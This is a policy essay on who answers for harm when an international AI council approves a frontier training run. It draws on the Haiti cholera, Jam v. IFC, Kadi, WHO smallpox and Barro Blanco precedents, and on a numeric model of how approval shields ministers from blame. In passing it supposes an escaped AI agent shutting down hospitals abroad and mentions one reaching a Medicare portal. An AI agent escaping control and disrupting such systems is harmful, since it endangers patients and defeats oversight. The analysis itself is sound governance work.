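The council would also not be responsible for everything A did with the approval. In 1994 the Security Council authorised Opération Turquoise, a French-led operation in Rwanda. The UN Secretary-General later told Rwanda's prime minister that the UN was not responsible for its acts because the operation had been under national command. The Commission accepts this reasoning for breaches that go beyond what the organisation asked for. If A's government let the company skip tests the council had required, the council could likewise deny responsibility.

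Article 17 is stricter about binding decisions. If the treaty obliged A to let approved projects proceed, the council could be responsible from the moment it decided, and B could seek a remedy before the training began. But B could not sue the council at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties to a case, so it would need another forum.

### Cholera in Haiti

Private victims usually turn to national courts, where international organisations tend to be immune. This immunity has a sensible purpose, which is to stop judges in any one country from blocking decisions that many countries have agreed on, but the burden falls on people the organisation has injured.

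In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti downstream from a UN peacekeeping base, and it killed nearly 10,000 people over the following years. The plaintiffs in the Second Circuit case *Georges v. United Nations* (2016) alleged that the UN had sent peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was endemic, without screening them, and that waste from the base had reached the river that supplied tens of thousands of Haitians with water. *US appeals court upholds UN immunity from Haiti cholera suit* (Mcfadden, 2016) reported that the claim was on behalf of 5,000 victims.

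Section 2 of a 1946 convention makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives immunity, but Section 29 obliges it to provide ways of settling private disputes. *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* explains that the UN's agreement with Haiti also required a standing claims commission, which nobody ever set up. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the cholera victims' claims because they would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

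The victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by offering no settlement. The American appeals court disagreed, for two main reasons:

1. Section 2 names a single exception to immunity, express waiver. By naming one, it excludes others.
2. A treaty is like a contract, and courts read one promise as a condition of another only when the wording is clear. Nothing in the convention makes immunity depend on Section 29.

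The UN did not appear in court. The US government argued for the UN's immunity instead, and the court gave that view great weight. On this reading, the UN stays immune even if it breaks its promise to offer a settlement. Victims who brought a similar class action over the same events, *LaVenture v. United Nations*, also lost in the Second Circuit.

Victims got slightly more from public criticism. Philip Alston, a UN human rights expert, called the organisation's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) replied that the judgment proved the position legally defensible, but agreed that the UN should now offer some remedy. In December 2016 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to Haitians for the UN's role and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the communities it had hit.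 Governments contributed only a small fraction of the money, and the UN paid no individual compensation through the courts.

An AI treaty might give its council the same immunity and the same vague duty to settle disputes. If so, patients in B could depend on the council's generosity, and on A's diplomats if the council were based in A.

### The coal plant in Gujarat

Other organisations have less protection. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, helped finance a coal-fired power station in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nearby fishers and farmers sued the IFC in Washington over damage to their water, air and livelihoods. They relied partly on a finding by the IFC's own watchdog that the IFC had supervised the project poorly.

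A 1945 American law gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments could then expect almost complete immunity, but people can now sue them over some commercial activities. The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) held that the organisations' immunity had narrowed in the same way. It added that this was only the default, and that an organisation's charter can specify a different level of immunity.

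The claimants still lost, because the exception for commercial activity applies only if a suit is "based upon" activity in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Jam v. IFC* explains that courts look for the core, or gravamen, of the complaint. In an earlier case, an American passenger could not sue an Austrian railway at home over an accident in Austria, although she had bought her ticket from an agent in the United States. The Indian claimants argued that the IFC had taken the important decisions at its headquarters in Washington. The D.C. Circuit (2021) held that the activity that caused the harm had occurred in India and upheld the dismissal. The Supreme Court refused to hear a final appeal on 25 April 2022, as SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* records, so the claimants received no money after seven years of litigation, although they had won a precedent.

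*Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court*, on EJIL: Talk!, predicted in its title that there would not "even be a trickle" of successful claims. The AI council would be even harder to sue under these rules. Its founders could write complete immunity into the treaty, and approving a training run is regulation, which courts seldom treat as commerce. The hospitals would also be in B, regardless of where the council voted.

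### Suing whoever carries out the decision

An injured person can sometimes avoid the organisation's immunity by suing the authority that carries out its decision. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, without giving him a hearing. The EU carried out the decision with a regulation that froze his assets across its territory.

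Kadi challenged the EU regulation. In 2008 the European Court of Justice accepted that it could not review the Security Council's resolution, but said it had to review whether the EU's own law respected fundamental rights. The EU had not told Kadi any of the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself. The court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix the fault.

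The European Commission sent him a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010, and the European Court of Justice confirmed the result in 2013. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, 11 years after adding him. The cases also put pressure on the Security Council, which in 2009 created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal.

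| Case | Defendant | What the claimants obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti cholera | The UN | Nothing in court; an apology and an underfunded aid plan outside it |
| Gujarat power station | The IFC | A ruling that its immunity was narrower; no compensation |
| Kadi | EU institutions | Two annulments, and eventually removal from the UN list |

Courts in A could review an AI decision in the same way if A's government carried it out through a licence or a ban. But this would help the company more than the patients. After a refusal, the company would resemble Kadi, because a public authority would be stopping a named party from doing what it wanted. The court could annul A's ban, although that might put A in breach of the treaty. After an approval, A's authorities would have done nothing directly to a patient in B. She might not be entitled to challenge the licence in A's courts, and she would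 probably learn of it only after she had been harmed. Court review could therefore make the council better prepared to defend its refusals than its approvals, which would be the wrong priority if approvals are what endanger people abroad.

### What confidentiality hides

Kadi's main complaint was that he couldn't answer evidence he had never seen. People who want to question a council have a similar problem if its files are secret.

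The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires its agency to keep declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. If it does, it must give every party enough information to judge whether a violation occurred. This rule works well for holding a cheating state to account but is much less useful for judging the agency itself.

| What happened | What the other parties learn from the agency |
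|---|---|
| The run broke the rules and the agency noticed | Enough to judge the violation |
| The run broke the rules and the agency missed it | Nothing |
| The run followed the rules, but the agency overlooked a danger | Nothing |
| The agency refused or delayed a safe run without good reason | Nothing |

The agency discloses material only when it has done its job. Its mistakes stay in its files unless someone else uncovers them. It also decides whether a violation occurred, so it controls whether outsiders get the material they would need to disagree with it.

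The clause still has a serious purpose. Rival companies and intelligence services would want the training code that states must hand over. A developer that expected leaks would resist inspection, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help somebody reproduce it. But the draft applies the same rule to the less sensitive information that makes up much of what a parliament needs to know, such as the date of the decision, who took it, which tests they relied on, and whether anybody objected.

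Secrecy would also affect the two publics differently. The clause binds the agency but not the state that sent in the report, so A's parliament could ask its own government for a copy of the application, and in some countries could insist. B's parliament has no such power over A's government and would have to ask the agency, which must refuse. If B had a seat on a council that voted in secret, its parliament might not even know how its own government had voted.

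### What home voters lose and people abroad gain

The council's approval doesn't oblige A to allow a project, so A's voters can still have one refused at home. But they now need foreign consent for a project to go ahead, which matters only when they want one that the council rejects.

People abroad gain some power to block projects. Any six of the other 14 members can block one by withholding their votes, so if B has a seat, its voters can press their government to be one of the six. They can't make A build anything, and they can't stop a project alone. People in a state without a seat gain only what the members choose to do for them.

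Whether this leaves A less democratic depends on what democracy is for. Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argued in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that critics of international organisations think too narrowly about majority votes. A constitutional democracy also limits what a temporary majority or a well-organised interest can do. On their account, a multilateral body can strengthen democracy at home in three ways:

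- It can weaken special interests that profit at everyone else's expense.
- It can protect the rights of individuals and minorities.
- It can improve public debate by bringing in better information and outside views.

They accept that people may lose some direct influence over decisions, and think that each organisation needs weighing on its merits.

The first argument applies readily to AI. A few companies stand to gain a great deal from permissive rules, while everyone shares the risks. In August 2025, investors and executives from the American AI industry launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. A's voters might get a decision closer to their own interests if the company also had to persuade nine governments that did not depend on its donations or taxes. The council could also help those voters by publishing its test results.

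Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi replied in *Multilateralism and Democracy* (2011) that special interests follow power. Companies can lobby international organisations as well as parliaments, and governments may join an organisation because it suits their most influential industries. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik answered that they had claimed only that multilateral bodies can strengthen democracy, not that they always do.

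Under the council's voting rule, Gartzke and Naoi's objection may apply more strongly to blocking a project than to approving one. The company needs the support of nine foreign governments, which is expensive, while a rival trying to stop the project would need only six to withhold theirs. The council might therefore be fairly well protected against a developer seeking a reckless approval but badly protected against one trying to delay a competitor. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one is more worried about wrongly approving a project or wrongly delaying it, but neither result would mean that A's voters had got their way.

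Keohane and his colleagues defend democracy within the states that take part. Their case for the council is that it might help A's citizens govern themselves better. Even if they are right, that doesn't explain why people in B should have a say.

### Whether everyone affected should have a say

One principle is that a decision should involve everyone whose interests it affects, which would give people in B a say. The principle has an obvious appeal when a hospital in one country closes because of a decision in another. Its main difficulty is working out who will be affected before the decision is made.

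The council's decision may affect patients in B if it approves the project, or people elsewhere who would have benefited from a new medicine if it refuses. Both groups have a claim to take part, because nobody yet knows which will be affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin followed this reasoning in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), arguing that the safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He concluded that this means giving virtually everybody a vote on virtually everything, and he accepted that as an ideal.

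Many people take the same conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. Robert Nozick had already offered a well-known counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will affect them all, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Sometimes a person has a right to decide a matter that is very important to others.

Nozick's example is less damaging to the case for an AI council than it seems, because the woman's suitors have no right to marry her, whereas patients in B have a right not to have their hospital shut down by foreign software. And if a system could cause a worldwide disaster, including nearly everyone in the decision would not be absurd. The principle is much weaker for ordinary effects. A new translation program may put translators in B out of work, but governments don't usually let foreigners vote on inventions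 that compete with them. If a council could refuse a project for any effect abroad, a safety rule would become a general right to object.

A more modest version would give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose, so people facing a serious danger would have more say than people facing a mild inconvenience. But somebody has to estimate the stakes, and for a frontier model, that estimate is much of what the council is supposed to produce.

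### Two claims to sovereignty

When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of the technology. Hürriyet Daily News reported that he returned a year later and urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate by sharing good practice.

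The democratic argument for this position is that American voters can remove the officials who regulate American companies, but not the delegates of 14 other states, some of which may not hold free elections. A government that obeyed those delegates would be taking orders from people its citizens never chose. The argument is strongest when the council refuses something harmless, perhaps to help another country's industry. It is weaker as a complaint that Americans would lose protection, because their government could always be stricter than the council.

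States without a frontier developer can also appeal to sovereignty. Their voters choose the officials who run their hospitals, but a company that answers to another government can put those hospitals at risk. Barbados's prime minister wanted a national switch to cut off foreign models partly for this reason. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's advisory body on AI, found that seven countries had taken part in all seven of the prominent international initiatives it examined, while 118, mostly poorer ones, had taken part in none. Leaving AI to national institutions would leave governments in that position dependent on the institutions of other countries.

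Building local expertise, as Kratsios recommended, would help B test the products it buys and repair its own systems, but it would do little about an unreleased agent that reaches B over the open internet, as one reached Australia's Medicare portal.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same 2026 meeting that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to the public should help to shape them. Washington and its critics can both accept that even though they disagree about which public a government should answer to when its companies' products can do harm abroad. American voters have a good claim to decide what risks they take themselves, but it is harder to see why their votes should decide what risks Barbadians take. Appeals to sovereignty can't settle the question, because the United States and Barbados are both sovereign.

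### Whether the council represents those at risk

A council would give people abroad a say only through their governments, and a government may want something quite different from what its citizens want. Ministers in B might vote for a risky project because A had promised them early access to the model. In an autocracy, ministers might want the model for surveillance, and the people most at risk could neither see the vote nor punish the ministers for it.

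Powerful states seem to pay for influence over votes. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared years when developing countries held a temporary seat on the Security Council with years when they did not. American aid to a country rose by about 59 per cent while it had a seat, and by more in years when the Council dealt with important crises. The study suggests that the American government valued those votes, though it doesn't show that the money changed particular ones. The aid went to governments, not to the people at risk from the Council's decisions.

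A small council makes this worse. Even if the 15 seats went to the world's 15 most populous states, about a third of humanity would live in countries with no seat. The ten smallest of those states, which together have under a fifth of the world's people, could approve a project over the objections of China, India, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan. Barbados, Australia and Norway would have no seat. A larger council could include them, but each government's vote would matter less, and A might find it easier to collect supporters who had not read the file.

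Membership still gives citizens in a democracy a way to hold their own government accountable for an approval, which they now lack. At present, B's minister can correctly say that nobody consulted her. If B sat on the council and the votes were public, B's parliament could question her about why she had approved a system that later closed B's hospitals, and she could lose her job over the answer.

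## How the design of the approval changes the result

Before ministers permit a project, they weigh how it would benefit them against the blame they expect if it goes wrong. An approval requirement changes this calculation even before the council reviews any files.

A project might be worth 10 units to A's government and carry a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would bring ministers 150 units of blame. (All figures in this example are imaginary.) Acting alone, the government expects 15 units of blame, so it refuses the project. If the council's approval would remove 40 per cent of the blame, a disaster would bring 90 units, the expected blame would fall to 9, and the government would apply for approval.

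Suppose A's government is considering 100 risky projects. It would permit 40 on its own authority, and another 30 only if the council's approval shielded it from blame. Without the treaty, 40 projects would go ahead. Under the treaty, the council would receive 70 applications and would have to approve fewer than 57 per cent of them to bring the total below 40. A council that rejected a third of its applications would look strict, but about 47 projects would still go ahead.

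The extra 30 projects are also the riskier ones. If every project has the same benefit and would bring the same blame, ministers acting alone permit any project with a chance of disaster below 6.7 per cent. With the shield, they apply for approval of any project below 11.1 per cent. The table is based on assumed average chances of disaster of 4 per cent for the first 40 projects and 9 per cent for the other 30.

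| What the council does | Projects that go ahead | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|
| No council exists | 40 | 1.6 |
| Approves all 70 | 70 | 4.3 |
| Approves 57% of each group | 40 | 2.5 |
| Approves 90% of the safer group and 10% of the riskier one | 39 | 1.7 |
| Makes the same choices and orders tests that halve the danger | 39 | 0.9 |

A council that chose at random would reduce the expected number of disasters only if it approved fewer than 37 per cent of applications. Refusing the riskier projects more often than the safer ones helps a great deal. But the council in the fourth row is still slightly worse than no council, because A's ministers were already turning down all the riskier projects.

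In this example, the council does the most good by making approved projects safer, but ministers may come to rely on that. If the shield stays the same and the tests halve the danger, ministers would apply even for a project that had a 20 per cent chance of disaster before the tests.

A 40 per cent shield is larger than most of the evidence supports. In the German experiment on bank failures, European supervision reduced the governing parties' loss of support by 11 per cent. A shield of that size would leave the expected blame in the first example at about 13, so the government would still refuse. It would change the decision only for borderline projects, such as one with a 7 per cent chance of disaster. The result therefore depends on the size of the shield as well as the council's strictness, and the design of the treaty affects both.

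### What each design does to the government

The four designs give A's ministers different jobs, and so different excuses.

| | Direct approval | State-submitted approval | Jurisdictional certification | Standards and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The developer, to the international body | The developer's government | The state, for its whole regime; developers apply at home | Nobody, unless national law requires a licence |
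| Who can refuse a project | The body, and the government if its own law allows | The body and the government | The national regulator | The government, if its law allows |
| Who supervises afterwards | The body, with the government's help | The government, with checks by the body | The national regulator, under the body's audits | The government; the body verifies and reports |
| Who answers first for harm | The company and the body | The company, the government and the body | The company and the government | The company and the government |

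Direct approval gives A's ministers the best excuse, because they may never have signed anything. They can say that the company applied, the experts agreed, and the government stayed out of it. A system of standards and verification gives them the weakest excuse, but also lets a determined government do as it likes.

State-submitted approval looks like the best compromise in theory, because outsiders can refuse the project and A's government has still signed the application. Its main disadvantage is that A's government chooses what information the application includes.

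### Certifying the regulator

Jurisdictional certification leaves licensing decisions to the national regulator. If a licensed system does harm, the country's ministers can say that an international body had certified their regulator, but that is a poor answer to questions about a system the body never examined. National officials read the application and signed the licence, and the country's parliament can summon them.

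The international body would have a narrower job, and it would be accountable for its standards and for any certificates it issued carelessly. Trager and colleagues would give board seats to technical experts, civil society groups, and states with and without frontier developers. They also want the body's procedures to stop governments from using it for unrelated political ends.

The case against certification is that the international body sees very little of each project. In civil aviation, one of the models for the proposal, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee aviation, but national authorities approve the aircraft. The American authority, the FAA, approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and most other countries accepted its judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019,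 killing 346 people.

An audit of the FAA's general procedures was unlikely to find a fault in one aircraft's flight-control software. But Congress questioned both the FAA and Boeing, and hardly anybody blamed the international organisation. Accountability therefore remained national, though this did not help the passengers.

Aviation has a better reason than AI to work this way, since no international body could examine every aircraft type and every airline. Belfield wrote in 2024 that governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that the few companies capable of frontier training runs did only one or two a year. That would be at most 20 runs a year, few enough for a modest staff to read every file. Reviewing each later round of post-training would take more people.

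Certification is a clumsy way to stop one reckless project. If a country's regulator licensed the project, the international body would have to threaten that country's whole AI industry or do nothing. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has a milder option. It puts countries with weak controls on a public list for closer monitoring before it recommends harsher measures.

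### Research on live smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) already reviews dangerous research on the smallpox virus one project at a time. It declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two official collections of the virus remain, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory. Tucker, in *Preventing the Misuse of Biology*, used WHO's oversight of this research to assess proposals for international review of other biology that states or terrorists could misuse.

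The two laboratories propose experiments and handle daily safety under their own governments' rules. A committee of experts reviews the proposals and advises WHO. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee oversees all research with the live virus, safety inspections at both sites and the sharing of viral DNA. It reports every year to WHO's member states at the World Health Assembly. Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a reposted press article, reports that WHO can refuse permission even though its public role is only advisory.

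A committee report, WHO (2004), recommended sending disagreements about genetic engineering to two further groups of experts, the second of which would make the final decision. Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reports that in November 2004 the committee itself voted to let researchers insert a marker gene that makes the smallpox virus glow green. The glow would quickly show which drugs had failed to stop the virus. The committee also recommended letting researchers splice smallpox genes into related, less dangerous viruses.

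In May 2005 the Assembly agreed with WHO's Director-General, Lee Jong-wook, that the committee should reconsider the splicing. CIDRAP News' *WHO smallpox vaccine reserve gains support* (2005) reported that more than half of the nearly 20 delegates who spoke were worried about the research, and that the Assembly took no formal vote.

Because the Assembly did not vote, people disagreed about what it had decided. Daniel Lavanchy, WHO's smallpox officer, thought it had stopped the splicing for now and allowed everything else. Two campaign groups, the Sunshine Project and the Third World Network, insisted that it had approved nothing and had only "noted" a report. *NGOs Call on WHO to Address Concerns, Reconsider Recommendations* (Chee, 2005) includes both accounts, one in the groups' press release and the other in a *Science* article.

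The dispute over genetic engineering in smallpox research is fairly good evidence that an international body can constrain a powerful government. A comment in GMWatch's *Open letter on destruction of small pox virus stocks* (2011) attributes the proposals to the United States, and WHO delayed one of them. According to the same comment, the Assembly told the Director-General in 2007 to ensure that smallpox research did not involve genetic engineering.

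Accountability was weaker because no member state had a vote to defend, which left WHO's officials to explain the outcome. Some governments also complained that researchers with an interest in continuing the work dominated the committee, and Lavanchy agreed that the United States had been a dominant force. At the committee's 2021 meeting, it was recorded that members from the two laboratories would become permanent representatives (WHO, 2022). The committee also recommended continuing the projects it had already approved and allowing one amendment.

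Governments can also disagree with an authorising body about what needs its approval. According to the campaigners' account in South-North Development Monitor, Sandia, an American government laboratory, began experiments with synthetic smallpox genes without asking WHO, saying that the Assembly's resolutions did not cover synthetic versions of the virus. An AI developer might similarly argue that several small training runs don't count as one large run. If the treaty leaves that question to A's government, the council may never see the project.

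WHO continues to supervise the laboratories after it approves their research. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 inspections since 2009, roughly one every two or three years at each site. But it lists none in Russia between February 2019 and October 2023. WHO had postponed inspections because of the pandemic. During that gap, in September 2019, a gas explosion started a fire at Vector, though Russian officials said the affected part of the building held no dangerous material.

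The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), but the inspections have continued. About three months after the withdrawal, WHO inspectors spent five days at the Atlanta laboratory. WHO (2026) reported that they found nothing needing immediate correction and requested a plan for further improvements.

Washington may have let the inspectors in partly because it wants someone to inspect the Russian collection. According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), CDC staff used to take part in the Russian inspections, and the United States lost its say in decisions about the collections by withdrawing. The United States therefore still accepts some of WHO's supervision but has less influence over it.

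Smallpox is an easier case than frontier AI. Only two official laboratories hold the virus, both belong to governments, and neither makes money from selling it. Even so, the collections still exist, although WHO's members recommended destroying them in 1996. In 2005 Lavanchy thought the remaining research would take "a couple of years", but in 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, with another review due by 2029. A temporary permission from an AI council would probably last as long as powerful members wanted it.

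### Carbon credits and the Barro Blanco dam

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Its Clean Development Mechanism let them meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects such as wind farms in developing countries. Each credit was supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere.

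A project needed both national and international approval. The host government had to confirm that it contributed to the country's sustainable development. The developer also chose and paid a private auditor to check the plan, and an international Executive Board of ten members then decided whether to register the project. Under the original rules, registration usually became final after eight weeks unless a government involved in the project or three Board members asked for a review, so the Board could approve a project by taking no action.

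The Board sometimes punished poor auditing, suspending the Norwegian firm DNV in 2008 and the British arm of the Swiss group SGS in 2009. But *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a 2016 study for the European Commission by Martin Cames and colleagues, concluded that 85 per cent of the projects it covered were unlikely to have produced extra emission cuts of the size they claimed. Many projects that probably did not deserve credits had passed two approvals and an audit.

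In 2011 the Board registered Barro Blanco, a dam on the Tabasará River in western Panama. Its reservoir would flood land belonging to the Ngäbe, an indigenous people, many of whom said nobody had consulted them properly. Several institutions had reason to examine the complaint.

| Who | What they checked | What they did about the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Panama's government | Environmental effects, and whether the dam helped sustainable development | Suspended construction in 2015, later fined the company, and withdrew its approval under the mechanism in 2016 |
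| The private auditor | Whether the plan, including the consultation, met the mechanism's rules | Endorsed the project |
| The Executive Board | The emissions calculation and the auditor's report | Registered the project |
| Dutch and German development banks | Their own lending standards | Faced an independent complaints panel, which criticised them in 2015 |

The complaints panel found that, before approving their loans, the banks should have established more clearly whether the indigenous authorities consented. The villagers had no comparable way to challenge the Executive Board. Governments negotiated for years over a procedure for appealing against its decisions but never adopted one.

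Panama's withdrawal undermined the company's claim to carbon credits, but it did not stop the dam. The reservoir had already begun to fill, and the dam started producing electricity in 2017. The mechanism decided only who could earn credits, so a company could build a dam without its approval. Training a frontier model without approval would break an AI treaty, so withdrawing approval should have more effect there.

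The division of labour is more worrying for AI. The Board concentrated on emissions and left sustainable development to Panama, while the auditor treated consultation as one item on a long list. Each could do its job tolerably well and still leave the villagers' main complaint unresolved. Similarly, the council might test whether an AI model can help build weapons, and A's regulator might check the company's security, without either examining what an escaped agent could do to hospitals in B. The treaty would need to specify who must examine each danger and who must act on objections from abroad.

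### Requiring a national decision as well

The treaty in the example leaves A free to stop an approved project, but A's ministers could let it go ahead without taking a further decision. The treaty could instead require A's government to issue its own licence after the council approves. Ministers would then have to decide again with the council's test results in front of them, and could not claim that they had merely forwarded an application. They could also withdraw the licence later, as Panama withdrew its approval.

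This takes more time and money, because two sets of officials may repeat the same work. A small state with no testers of its own might copy the council's conclusions and issue them as its own.

The national decision also needs published reasons. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

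Rasser proposes a permanent review agency with emergency powers set out in law. Under the proposal, the United States and its allies would eventually accept one another's reviews. Such an agency would give Congress officials to question and review records to ask about.

### Recording votes and reasons

If every government on the council had to vote by name and give reasons, each country's parliament could ask its government why it had approved a project. The same rule would have shortened the 2005 smallpox dispute, because the Assembly's members would have known what they had decided.

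Recorded votes make bribery easier. If one government promises another aid in return for its support, a public vote lets the first government check that it got what it paid for, which a secret ballot would not. The rise in American aid to countries with temporary seats on the Security Council suggests that this is a real problem. However, a secret ballot would also prevent parliaments from checking the votes, and a government with good spies might find out anyway.

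The council's reasons for a decision can also reveal how to make a model do something dangerous. The council could publish a short explanation at once and let a few members of each parliament read the technical part in private. This is worse than full publication, because those members couldn't tell voters everything they had learned, but much better than publishing nothing.

### Ending approval by silence

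Both the Clean Development Mechanism and the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It allow a project to gain approval because a deadline has passed. A safer rule would send the application to the full council when the deadline expires and require a recorded vote by a second fixed date. Training could not begin in the meantime.

Harmless projects would sometimes be delayed, and companies would have to pay for idle staff and computers. A voting deadline also doesn't guarantee that delegates will read the file. If overworked, they might approve it to reduce their backlog or refuse it to protect themselves. The council could reduce the burden by letting small, routine runs proceed without a vote and keeping the strict rule for projects that could do serious harm.

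### Making approval no defence

A treaty could state that approval does not protect a company or government from a claim for compensation. American law on medical products shows how much the wording matters. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims by injured patients. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a musician who had lost her arm keep the damages she had won over a drug's warnings, although the federal regulator had approved the label. Congress had expressly limited state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs.

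If approval gave no legal protection, careful companies might resent it. They would pay for the tests, hand over documents that victims could later use against them, and still face the same lawsuits as a careless rival. A fairer clause would let an approval count as evidence of care, but only if the applicant had disclosed what it knew and met the council's conditions.

The clause would do little for B unless the treaty also provided for a court or arbitration. Voters in A could still forgive their ministers because of the approval, whatever the treaty's terms.

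### Supervising the project after approval

Continuing supervision lets the council pause a run if new dangers appear, but its inspectors need regular access to a company's most valuable secrets. Other states might try to recruit those inspectors.

Belfield describes a proposed check that reveals less. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the check could help find a hidden run but wouldn't reveal a danger in an approved one.

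A body that supervises its own approvals may also be slow to admit a mistake. In 2005 the smallpox campaigners asked WHO for a laboratory safety review separate from the committee that recommended research. An AI council could keep its inspectors separate from the officials who assess applications, and let the inspectors order a short pause without first asking those officials.

More supervision by the council could also give A's ministers a better excuse, since people tend to blame whoever carries out a policy. It would therefore be better for A's own regulator to supervise the company day to day, while the council checks the regulator's work and keeps the power to stop the run.

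### Paying the victims

A compensation fund could pay victims whom the company can't pay, or who can't prove that anybody was at fault. It could also cancel the shield in the first example, where approval removed 60 of the 150 units of blame. If A's government had to pay into the fund whenever an approved project caused a disaster, and the payment mattered to ministers as much as those 60 units, the expected cost would return to 15 and the government would again refuse the project. In practice, ministers may care much less about the treasury's money than about their own jobs.

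Compensation funds can also run out. Oil importers pay into international funds that cover damage from tanker spills beyond the shipowner's share. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the ship's insurer and the fund together had about €171.5 million available, but a Spanish court later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion. An AI fund could face a similar gap if AI failures harmed hospital patients in several countries within a week.

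Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds can't deal with a catastrophe, because they assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It concludes that only licensing, independent tests and a legal power to stop a project beforehand would work.

For smaller disasters, if all companies pay the same amount into the fund, a careful developer subsidises a reckless one. Charging more for riskier projects would be fairer, but somebody would have to estimate the risk, and companies would dispute the estimates. The fund should also be able to recover its payments from a company that broke the rules or a government that failed to supervise it. Its managers would then have a financial reason to find out who was at fault, even after paying the victims.
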